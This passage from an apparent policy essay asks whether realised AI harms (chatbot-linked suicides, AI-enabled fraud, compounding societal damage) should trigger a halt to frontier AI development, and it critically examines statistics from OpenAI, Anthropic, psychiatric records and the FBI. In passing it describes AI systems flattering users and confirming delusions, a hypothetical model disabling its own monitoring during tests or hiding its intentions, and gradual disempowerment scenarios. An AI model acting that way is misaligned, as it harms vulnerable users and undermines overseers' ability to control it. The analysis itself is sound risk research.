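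But tiny risks also raise a harder objection. If every user benefits from a chatbot and runs a minute risk of dying, each might sensibly accept that risk, even though some of them will almost certainly die. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends judging policies by each person's prospects beforehand. Buyers of the car in TU Delft's example accept a similar trade-off. The objection is less convincing for chatbots, because someone in a mental health crisis probably runs a much higher risk than the average user. HSE also recognises that a hazard with a low average risk can be unfair to vulnerable groups.

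### Whether to subtract the benefits

Suppose a chatbot contributes to sixty suicides a year and dissuades two hundred other people from killing themselves. If deaths count the same however they are distributed, it seems that averted deaths should count too, so the chatbot saves a net 140 lives a year. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reasons this way about electricity, which kills several people in Britain every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines.

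One reply is that the developer may be able to remove the harm and keep the benefit. A carmaker can't excuse faulty brakes by pointing to the lives its airbags have saved, because it could fix the brakes and keep the airbags. Similarly, if a developer can stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide without making it worse at helping suicidal users, the two hundred deaths it averts don't excuse the sixty it causes. If the same warmth and willingness to talk causes both the benefit and the harm, the developer has to trade one against the other.

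For a halt, the relevant benefits are also different. Existing chatbots would stay in use, so they would continue to avert suicides. What a halt would cost is the additional benefit of the next model, which nobody has observed yet. By the same reasoning, past deaths matter to a halt mainly as a guide to what the next model would do. (Whether a halt would reduce the harm from current models is a separate question.)

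Officials might not need to keep a running count of averted deaths, which would be very hard. According to Koessler and colleagues, risk thresholds typically measure only harm, and benefits matter in deciding how much harm is acceptable. Officials could therefore set a higher threshold for a very useful technology from the start.

All this makes premise 1 less obvious than it looked. TU Delft puts road deaths in the Netherlands at about 650 a year, yet nobody proposes to stop developing better cars. If an AI disaster killed fifty people, people would probably want a halt because they saw it as a sign of worse to come, not because of the fifty deaths alone. A large enough number of deaths might justify a halt by itself, but it would have to be far above fifty.

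### The argument from compounding

1. Harms from AI weaken the institutions that would otherwise contain them.
2. Past some critical point, a modest shock can then cause a collapse.
3. Society could not recover from the collapse, so it has to act before reaching that point.
4. Therefore, developers should halt while the harm so far is still well short of a catastrophe.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways in which AI could cause human extinction or permanent collapse. In the "decisive" version, a superintelligent system brings about an abrupt catastrophe. In the "accumulative" version, smaller disruptions gradually make society less resilient, until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The mechanism has four steps:

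1. Something goes wrong locally, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. The effects spread through connected systems, as when the failure of one power station affects the rest of the grid.
3. The effects grow, because other systems build on the faulty output or feed it back.
4. At a critical threshold, a small further disturbance changes how the whole system behaves.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them for attacks. Governments watch citizens so closely that people censor themselves, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Unstable financial markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, which makes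 order harder to restore, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The blackout in this scenario would easily meet a single-incident test, but a halt would then come far too late. Fraud and cyber losses resemble some of the damage that precedes the blackout. Chatbot-linked self-harm fits the scenario less well, since even many suicides would not obviously make a country less able to cope with a power cut.

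How could anyone tell that a critical point was near? Kasirzadeh describes the mechanism in words, but a toy model, with invented numbers, helps to answer the question. Let D be the outstanding damage to society, on a scale where 100 means that nobody can repair anything. New harm adds h units a year, and society repairs this much a year:

0.5 × D × (1 − D/100)

At first, more damage leads to more repair. Eventually, the damage starts to disable the people and institutions that do the repairing, such as emergency services and insurers.

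| New harm per year (h) | Where damage settles | Sudden extra damage that would cause collapse | Years for a small shock to shrink by about two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | More than 60 | About 3 |
| 12 | 40 | More than 20 | 10 |
| 13 | It keeps growing | None needed | It doesn't shrink |

Society can never repair more than 12.5 units of harm a year, so an increase in new harm from 12 to 13 units a year is disastrous, while the much larger increase from 8 to 12 is not. An official who tracked only new harm would have little reason to worry about the increase from 12 to 13. To find the limit, the official would also need to know how quickly society repairs damage and how that rate changes under strain.

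Recovery time is a better warning sign. In this model, society recovers more slowly from small shocks as it nears the critical point, a pattern ecologists call critical slowing down. Officials could look for the same trend in, for example, how long hospitals take to restore their systems after a cyberattack or how long fraud losses stay high after a surge.

Ecologists have had mixed results with this method. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, found that common warning indicators could have severe error rates, missing real transitions or raising false alarms, even under favourable assumptions. *Early warning signals* (2013) adds that some abrupt changes driven by chance events may not be predictable at all. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a negative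 result for the collapse of honey bee colonies. If temperature readings can't give a usable warning about a beehive, a reliable warning about a whole society seems unlikely.

Recorded harm can stay low while the danger grows. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh applies Kasirzadeh's distinction to financial crises. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash. Until reserves fell below a critical level, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties didn't prompt stricter rules. Vredenburgh therefore doubts that an accident would prompt a ban on AI in time to prevent this kind of collapse, and recommends testing the resilience of the whole system. Central banks do this with stress tests, which estimate whether banks would survive a sudden shock, but nobody has developed an equivalent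 for AI's effects on society.

Vredenburgh also draws on Johanna Thoma's work on the precautionary principle, the idea that we should avoid choices with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Each new AI model may add too little risk to justify caution, while all of them together add a great deal. The principle doesn't specify whether a government should judge the models one at a time or together. An aggregate trigger would at least settle this before the government has to decide about a particular release.

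*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a gradual catastrophe that a count of harms could miss altogether. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI replaces most human labour, people lose wages and economic influence. Companies can use their profits from AI to shape laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people. Governments could support those who lose their jobs, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Eventually, people might be unable to influence the institutions they live under, or even to secure basic necessities.

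Life might seem to be improving for much of this process. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the economy could grow quickly and that crime could fall. A trigger based on deaths and losses might therefore be further than ever from being met while people were losing control. Similarly, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice subtle losses of control until they had already given up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring other things, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They leave open where any tipping points are, as does Kasirzadeh.

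A sociological objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for including feedback that worsens the risks but omitting feedback that would restrain them. Both describe a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas Jedlička expects political movements and conflict to change the course of events. This criticism seems right about the scenarios but slightly unfair to the papers, since Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and Kulveit's group explains that resistance might fail because the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other.

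The objection also does little to show that a halt trigger is unnecessary, because a halt would be one form of the resistance Jedlička expects. The argument from compounding gives good reasons to monitor how well society is coping, but it doesn't yet establish what level of harm should lead to a halt.

### The argument from evidence

1. Developers try to prevent their models from behaving in certain ways, such as encouraging self-harm.
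2. The models keep behaving in those ways.
3. So developers can't reliably control their models.
4. More capable models could cause a catastrophe if developers controlled them no better.
5. Therefore, developers should halt until they have better control.

This argument doesn't depend on the number of victims. A failure that hurt nobody, such as the attack by a swarm of AI agents that worried Amodei, could count as evidence.

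Research on how people respond to accidents supports this way of thinking. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) argues that no formula based only on the number of deaths can capture an accident's effect on society, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. Paul Slovic, who co-wrote that paper, gave an example in *Perception of Risk* (1987). A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can have enormous consequences.

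The argument fits some harms better than others. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is doing something its developer tried to prevent, and so is a model that flatters users excessively, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did after an update in 2025. A model that writes a convincing email for a fraudster may be following instructions. That shows a weakness in the safeguards against misuse, but it is little evidence of whether the model might act against its developer's wishes. Cyberattacks could fall into either group, depending on whether a person or the AI chose the target.

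The number of failures is weak evidence by itself. If a well-controlled model fails once in a million conversations, a billion conversations will still produce about a thousand failures, enough for years of news coverage. The failure rate is more informative, as is what happens after the developer tries to fix the problem.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes this more precise:

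odds of poor control after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if control is poor) / P(evidence if control is good)

Using invented figures, suppose a failure recurs after an attempted fix half the time if the developer's control is poor, and a tenth of the time if it is good. One recurrence then makes the odds of poor control five times higher, and three independent recurrences make them 125 times higher. If all three come from the same overlooked bug, however, they are little more evidence than one recurrence.

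The most serious objection is that small failures may be poor evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. A model may flatter people because its training rewarded answers that users liked, while a model that helped build a biological weapon might do so for an unrelated reason. Industrial safety has had a similar problem. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. Slips and falls had different causes from explosions, so managers could learn little about the risk of one from the rate of the other. Similarly, a model that hid its intentions might produce fewer small failures than a clumsy but harmless one.

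Part of this objection has a good reply. Two failures with different causes can both depend on whether a developer can predict what its model will do. When users discover harmful behaviour that the developer's tests missed, its tests become harder to trust in general, including those it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards or a pause. The reply has limits, since a company might be much better at testing for knowledge of weapons than at predicting the effect of a long conversation on a distressed person.

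A developer could also argue that finding and correcting a failure quickly shows that it has control, which is reasonable if the correction lasts. Developers would also have a stronger case if each new generation of models failed less often than the last under the same conditions, because premise 4 assumes that control won't improve as models become more capable. The argument for a halt is strongest when similar failures return after several fixes and in successive models, and when users keep finding them before the developer does.

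### What each argument would have a trigger measure

The argument for adding up harms supports a trigger based on a total, such as the number of deaths AI contributed to over a fixed period. The threshold would have to be far above fifty and take into account the benefits of new models. Financial losses would need a separate count, preferably of people ruined by them.

The argument that harms compound supports a trigger based on a trend. Officials would look for signs that institutions were recovering more slowly from shocks or doing worse in stress tests. They would also have to track how much influence people retained, even while recorded harm was falling, to cover gradual disempowerment.

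The argument from evidence supports a trigger based on a pattern of failures, such as the same dangerous behaviour returning after three fixes and in two successive models. This trigger would not require a minimum number of victims.

A trigger based on total harm could easily apply in different cases from one based on a pattern of failures. An old chatbot with a well-understood flaw could set off the first if it contributed to hundreds of deaths a year, even if those deaths revealed nothing new about its developer's control. A new model that repeatedly disabled its own monitoring during tests could set off the second, even if it hurt nobody.

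## Chatbot-linked self-harm: what the figures show

A trigger based on total harm would need an estimate of how many suicides chatbots contribute to, and nobody has one. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, researchers have rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and psychiatrists have searched patients' records for mentions of chatbots. These figures mostly count distressed people who use chatbots, many of whom would be distressed anyway. Excess harm is the observed amount of a harm minus its baseline, the amount that would have occurred without AI, and for suicide that baseline is very large.

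### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

The most quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated how often three kinds of sign appear in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
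| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The rows can't be added together because a user who shows two kinds of sign appears in two rows.

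To find these users, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of how each kind of distress appears in conversation, asked clinicians to review them, and used a detection system to flag matches. The company warns that such a system must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. When the signs are rare, false alarms can make up much of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a thousand is planning suicide in a given week, and that the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.2 million of the 800 million users, and about 480,000 of those, or 40%, would be false alarms. OpenAI gives no error rates for its estimates, though it says that small differences in method can change the estimates significantly.

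The one-week period also makes the figures hard to interpret. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the share over a year would be 0.15%. If they were different people every week, it would be 52 times as high, or 7.8%. With a range that wide, OpenAI's figure gives little reason to think that ChatGPT users are more or less suicidal than other people.

Later accounts often confuse the categories. Gomez and colleagues write that about 0.07% of weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation, but the 0.07% covers only psychosis and mania. Including suicidal planning would raise the total to between 1.2 million and 1.76 million people, depending on how much the groups overlap. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, describes the 0.15% as the share of users who express suicidal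 ideation, a broader category than the explicit signs of planning or intent that the figure covers.

By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If 0.15% of them still showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1.35 million people a week, but the share may well have changed. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported results from tests of how ChatGPT responds, but no newer estimate of the share. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October, according to Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026).

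Tests of ChatGPT's responses are relevant to the argument from evidence because they concern how well the developer controls its model. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its updated model and other safeguards had cut by 65% the rate of responses that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new model met the standards 91% of the time, up from 77%. In May 2026, the company reported a 50% improvement in safe responses during long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm.

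These are real improvements, but OpenAI didn't publish the rate before the 65% reduction, so nobody outside the company can work out how many suicidal users still get a bad answer. The 9% failure rate on the difficult test doesn't show this either, because OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong. Clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a response was desirable.

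### Ratings of 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. A small AI model removed mostly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the disempowerment potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

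The larger model classified 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. This figure measures the user's condition, not how Claude responded. Most conversations with vulnerable users had no explicit self-harm content. A notable proportion included passive suicidal thoughts, and far fewer included plans.

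In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Sharma and colleagues think this rate is probably a lower bound, because people often don't realise they have been misled, and those who do may not return to the conversation to say so. They calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user.

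The ratings are rough. The larger model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can confuse moderate with severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise or assuming that they apply to other companies' chatbots. They also examined each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't learn whether anyone later came to harm.

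The finding that the problem is growing comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a limited time. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models, but the rise was too gradual for those releases alone to explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings. If Claude was making fewer ordinary mistakes, users would also have had fewer of them to complain about, so troubling conversations would make up a larger share of the sample.

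Gomez and colleagues apply this rise to the rate of severe cases, although it concerns a broader category in a separate set of conversations. They rightly point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's categories overlap but don't match, so officials can't compare or add the two companies' figures.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave the flagged conversations more thumbs up than average. A company that trained its models on such ratings could reward the behaviour it wants to prevent, and it would not learn of the problem from its users or its satisfaction figures.

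### Psychiatric records and case reports

Medical records come closer to measuring harm, because a clinician has at least examined the patient. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) used notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers searched the notes for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read those patients' notes, which left 73 people.

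Chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis in 28 of the 73 patients. Seventeen of those 28 were having their first psychotic episode. The researchers classed the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases, and as the catalyst for new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, which later became known for flattery. The timing is consistent with the idea that flattery feeds delusions, but it could also reflect the growing popularity of chatbots and the fact that more than half of the study period fell after the release. Bergson and colleagues say that their design can't establish causation. They also list as limitations their use of a single hospital system, an unvalidated rating method, and notes that may miss many cases, since clinicians can't record chatbot use they never hear about.

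The 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone in the search. Bergson and colleagues write that this figure converges with OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania, 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. But their figure covers hospital patients over three years, while OpenAI's cover users in one week and individual messages, so the similarity means very little.

Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark carried out a similar search of the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients, covering September 2022 to June 2025. Notes on 126 patients mentioned chatbots, and notes on 38 described use that might have harmed the patient. Eleven of the 38 cases mainly involved delusions, and six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to relieve loneliness or learn about their illness.

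Clinicians hadn't routinely asked about chatbots, so the true numbers could be much higher. Nobody knows how the 38 patients would have fared without a chatbot. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that record entries about potentially harmful use clearly increased over time. The increase could reflect more harm, more chatbot use, or more interest among clinicians after press coverage.

These caveats can disappear when someone enters a study in a database. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, presents the Danish study as evidence of realised harm, stating that chatbot use has "directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides. The researchers made no such claim. An aggregate trigger that took its numbers from a database like this would repeat the error.

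Case reports and news stories give more detail about how a chatbot might contribute. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, includes at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had played a part. The review urges caution because these accounts rest on what journalists and families observed. Some patients may also have had an unnoticed illness before they used a chatbot.

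### Surveys and evidence of benefit

Surveys reach people who never see a psychiatrist, but they rarely separate cause from effect. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, surveyed 20,847 American adults in April and May 2025, according to MyChesCo's *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds*. The resulting paper, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, reports that daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms than people who didn't use AI.

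Depressed people may simply turn to chatbots more often. The increase in symptoms was slightly smaller for people who used AI several times a day than for those who used it once a day, whereas one might expect the heaviest users to be the most depressed if chatbots caused the depression. The difference was within the margin of error, however.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a September 2026 review, cites a long-term study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. That supports the same explanation, though dependence on AI could also contribute to depression and anxiety.

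The review also cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% of whom said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. The first figure is almost a hundred times OpenAI's 0.15%, but the two don't conflict, because OpenAI estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning in one week, whereas the adolescents reported what chatbots had done and judged for themselves what counted as encouragement. An answer that a teenager considers encouragement might seem to a clinician like clumsy sympathy. Even so, if only a tenth of the self-harm reports were accurate, a chatbot would have encouraged more than one adolescent in a hundred to self-harm.

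Evidence that chatbots help people is no easier to apply. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of a chatbot built for mental health care, cites only a handful of studies in which generative AI tools of this kind improved symptoms or well-being. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* covers more studies, but only of programs meant to treat symptoms, and some of those chatbots follow fixed rules instead of generating text. Many people use general-purpose chatbots instead. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents had used them for mental health. Good results from a supervised treatment program don't establish that a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT helps people who use it on their own.

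The same chatbot conversation could help one person and harm another. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts who seek support from chatbots, refers to a theory that feeling like a burden on others contributes to the desire to die. Someone who won't call a friend for this reason might feel better after talking to a chatbot. But they might also talk to it instead of telling anyone who could have helped, and the chatbot may not recognise the danger. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) cites research in which such tools underestimated suicide risk.

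### The number of suicides to expect anyway

Suppose that 800 million people use ChatGPT, and that 10 in every 100,000 of them die by suicide each year. Even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, the number of users who died by suicide each year would be:

800,000,000 × 10 / 100,000 = 80,000

If ChatGPT changed the suicide rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent 800 deaths a year, sixteen times the figure of 50 in SB 53.

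The same problem applies to more recent figures. The study of the mental health chatbot reports more than 720,000 suicides a year worldwide, or about 9 per 100,000 people. The US rate was 13.7 per 100,000 in 2024, according to KFF Health News' *CDC*.

| Weekly users | Suicides per 100,000 people a year | Expected suicides among users | Effect of a 1% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 10 (round figure) | 80,000 | 800 |
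| 900 million | 8.8 (worldwide) | 79,000 | 790 |
| 900 million | 13.7 (United States) | 123,000 | 1,230 |

ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of any population, and they may be younger, richer or lonelier than average. Each of these differences would change the baseline. The last two rows differ by 44,000 deaths, more than fifty times the 800 that a 1% effect would add or remove in the first row. Comparing the number of users who die by suicide with a national average is therefore not enough to measure ChatGPT's effect.

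### What lawsuits and counts of distress leave out

If 80,000 ChatGPT users died by suicide each year, that would be about 1,500 in an average week. Some would have discussed suicide with the chatbot. If 5% had, families could find 4,000 such conversations a year, even if ChatGPT had caused none of the deaths. A particular conversation may still be appalling, and a court may have good reason to hold the company responsible. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes several families who have gone to a San Francisco courtroom with claims that ChatGPT drove people to self-harm or suicide.

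But lawsuits can only reveal one side of the total:

excess deaths = deaths caused − deaths prevented

If ChatGPT caused 2,000 suicides a year and prevented 1,200, it would add 800 deaths overall, whereas if it caused 200 and prevented 1,000, it would save 800 lives. In either case, a hundred families could bring well-founded lawsuits. Prevented suicides don't lead to lawsuits, and many people whom a conversation helped will never know how close they were to suicide.

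Counts of distressed conversations have a different weakness. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million users a week with signs of suicidal planning doesn't include what happened to them afterward. Even if all 1,500 weekly deaths came from this group, more than 99.8% of its members would survive the week.

The count and the number of deaths can also move in opposite directions. If ChatGPT became better at listening, more people might confide in it, and the count would rise while deaths fell. If it started cutting off people who mentioned suicide, they might stop mentioning it, and the count would fall even if more of them died.

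Suicide rates can show only the difference between the deaths a chatbot causes and the deaths it prevents. This is a further difficulty for anyone who thinks the deaths prevented shouldn't cancel out the deaths caused. A government that wanted to count only the deaths caused would have to investigate deaths one at a time and decide in each case whether the person would have lived without the chatbot.

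### Suicide rates in whole populations

Comparing suicide rates between populations that use chatbots more and less could, in principle, reveal chatbots' net effect on suicide, but no one seems to have published such a study. National trends are a poor substitute. KFF Health News reports a little over 48,800 American suicides in 2024, about 500 fewer than the year before, while chatbot use was growing quickly. Axios' *Young adult suicide rates are rising almost nationwide* (2025) reports that the rate among Americans aged 18 to 27 rose from 13.8 per 100,000 in 2014 to 16.4 in 2024. But ChatGPT only launched in November 2022, and the national rate had already risen 37% between 2000 and 2018.

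Research on 988, the American suicide hotline, offers a model for studying chatbots. Scientific American reports that researchers estimated how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide if the hotline hadn't launched in July 2022. Actual deaths were 11% lower than this estimate, a difference of more than 4,300. ChatGPT appeared four months after the hotline, so a researcher could have used almost the same comparison to credit the chatbot. The hotline is a more plausible explanation because suicides fell by 18% in the ten states where calls increased most. A similar study of chatbots would need data on how heavily people in each state use them.

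The fall is also some evidence against chatbots having a very large harmful effect on young Americans, but a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. A 1% increase in suicides in this age group and period would have been about 390 deaths, less than a tenth of the fall that the researchers attributed to the hotline.

Better data may take years. *Suicide mortality and suicide method trends in the Region of the Americas* (Lange, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) was published in October 2026, but its figures end in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. They hope to find signs that predict a crisis, which could help companies decide when to restrict access or alert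 a parent. Because the participants will be people with mental illness, the results will be less informative about the hundreds of millions of other users, among whom even a tiny change in risk could mean hundreds of deaths.

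## AI-enabled fraud and cyber losses: what the figures show

Fraud is easier to add up than self-harm because most victims can put a dollar figure on their losses. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints. Reported losses came to $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The AI section of the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, including $632 million from investment fraud.

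Most of the methods are old, but AI has made them cheaper to carry out. Scammers use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations, each worded differently, and they make videos in which a celebrity seems to recommend an investment. In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or a supplier and persuade an employee to wire them money. A cloned voice can make the request more convincing. Criminals also use cloned voices in "distress" scams, imitating a relative in trouble. These calls frighten people a great deal, but victims reported losing just over $5 million to them.

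| Crime type | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
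| Ransomware | $0 | $32 million | 0% |
| All complaints | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

People aged 60 or over filed 3,143 of the complaints that mention AI and lost $352 million, an average of about $112,000 each. The number that matters under limited aggregation is how many people were ruined. The FBI roughly indicates this for internet crime in general by reporting that 12,444 people in this age group lost more than $100,000, but it gives no such count for crime involving AI.

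### What the AI label records

The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The label does not require proof that the criminal used AI, or that the victim would have kept the money without it.

Figures based on victims' reports can both undercount and overcount AI-enabled fraud. A man who loses his savings to a stranger online has no way of knowing whether a chatbot wrote the messages, so he may not mention AI. A woman who puts money into a fake fund that promises to trade with AI probably will mention it, even if the scammers wrote every word themselves.

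The FBI compares the $632 million with the $8.65 billion lost to all investment fraud and infers that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the comparison can't show it, because the other $8 billion would look the same if the scammers had used no AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article for security professionals, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure is a minimum for the losses AI caused only if AI made the difference in every labelled case, or if it caused enough unlabelled losses to make up for the cases where it didn't.

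The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so the losses by type should add up to the total. For AI-related complaints, they add up to about $799 million, and the FBI doesn't explain the remaining $95 million. It also didn't record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so nobody can use this series to tell whether AI-related fraud is growing.

### How much depends on attribution

The labelled losses fall $107 million short of $1 billion, the amount in SB 53. They wouldn't meet that law's test even if they were larger, since they come from thousands of incidents, but suppose a government adopted $1 billion a year as an aggregate trigger. Let p be the share of the labelled losses that AI caused, and q the share of all other reported losses that it caused. Then:

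excess loss = p × $0.893 billion + q × $19.984 billion

Losses caused by AI would total $1 billion if AI caused all the labelled losses and 0.5% of the others. If it caused half of the labelled losses, it would need to have caused 2.8% of the others. If it caused none of the labelled losses, it would need to have caused 5% of the others.

The trigger would be met if AI caused 4.8% of all reported losses, and the labelled complaints account for 4.3%. Nobody can estimate AI's share to within half a percentage point. An AI company could argue for 2%, or $418 million, and a critic could argue for 10%, or $2.1 billion. I doubt that even a carefully chosen threshold would help much while both estimates remained credible.

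### Fraud that would have happened anyway

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give a formula for the harm that AI adds to cyberattacks, and it works for fraud too:

added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the loss from each success. The first bracket describes the world with AI, and the second describes the world without it.

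Suppose a gang sends a million messages a year, one recipient in 10,000 pays, and the average loss is $20,000. The gang takes $2 million. With a chatbot, it sends three million better-written messages and 1.5 recipients in 10,000 pay, so it takes $9 million, of which AI added $7 million. The FBI would label anywhere from none to all of the $9 million as AI-related, depending on how many victims noticed the AI and reported it. AI added less than $7 million if some of the new victims would otherwise have lost the same savings to a different gang.

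When AI replaces human workers in a scam, its use may not increase losses at all. The largest source of loss in the FBI's figures is cryptocurrency investment fraud, at $7.2 billion. Much of it comes from criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to run the scams. If one of these organisations replaced half its workers with chatbots and still defrauded the same number of people, AI would write half the messages without adding to the losses.

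Past trends can also be used to estimate a baseline. Reported losses grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released, and by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. So losses were already growing quickly for other reasons, and they have grown more slowly since chatbots became popular. Growth might have slowed further without AI, so the slowdown doesn't prove that AI had little effect. The table starts from the $10.3 billion reported in 2022 and shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed growth rate.

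| Assumed yearly growth without AI | Expected losses in 2025 | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $17.8 billion | $3.1 billion more |
| 25% | $20.1 billion | $0.8 billion more |
| 30% | $22.6 billion | $1.8 billion less |

The last row is plausible because banks also use AI to spot suspicious payments. The other growth rates are plausible too, so a government could reach very different conclusions depending on which rate it assumed.

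The FBI's label also doesn't identify the model a criminal used. Even a perfect estimate of AI's share wouldn't show how much of the loss came from frontier models and how much from small, free ones that a halt wouldn't affect.

### Software flaws found and exploited

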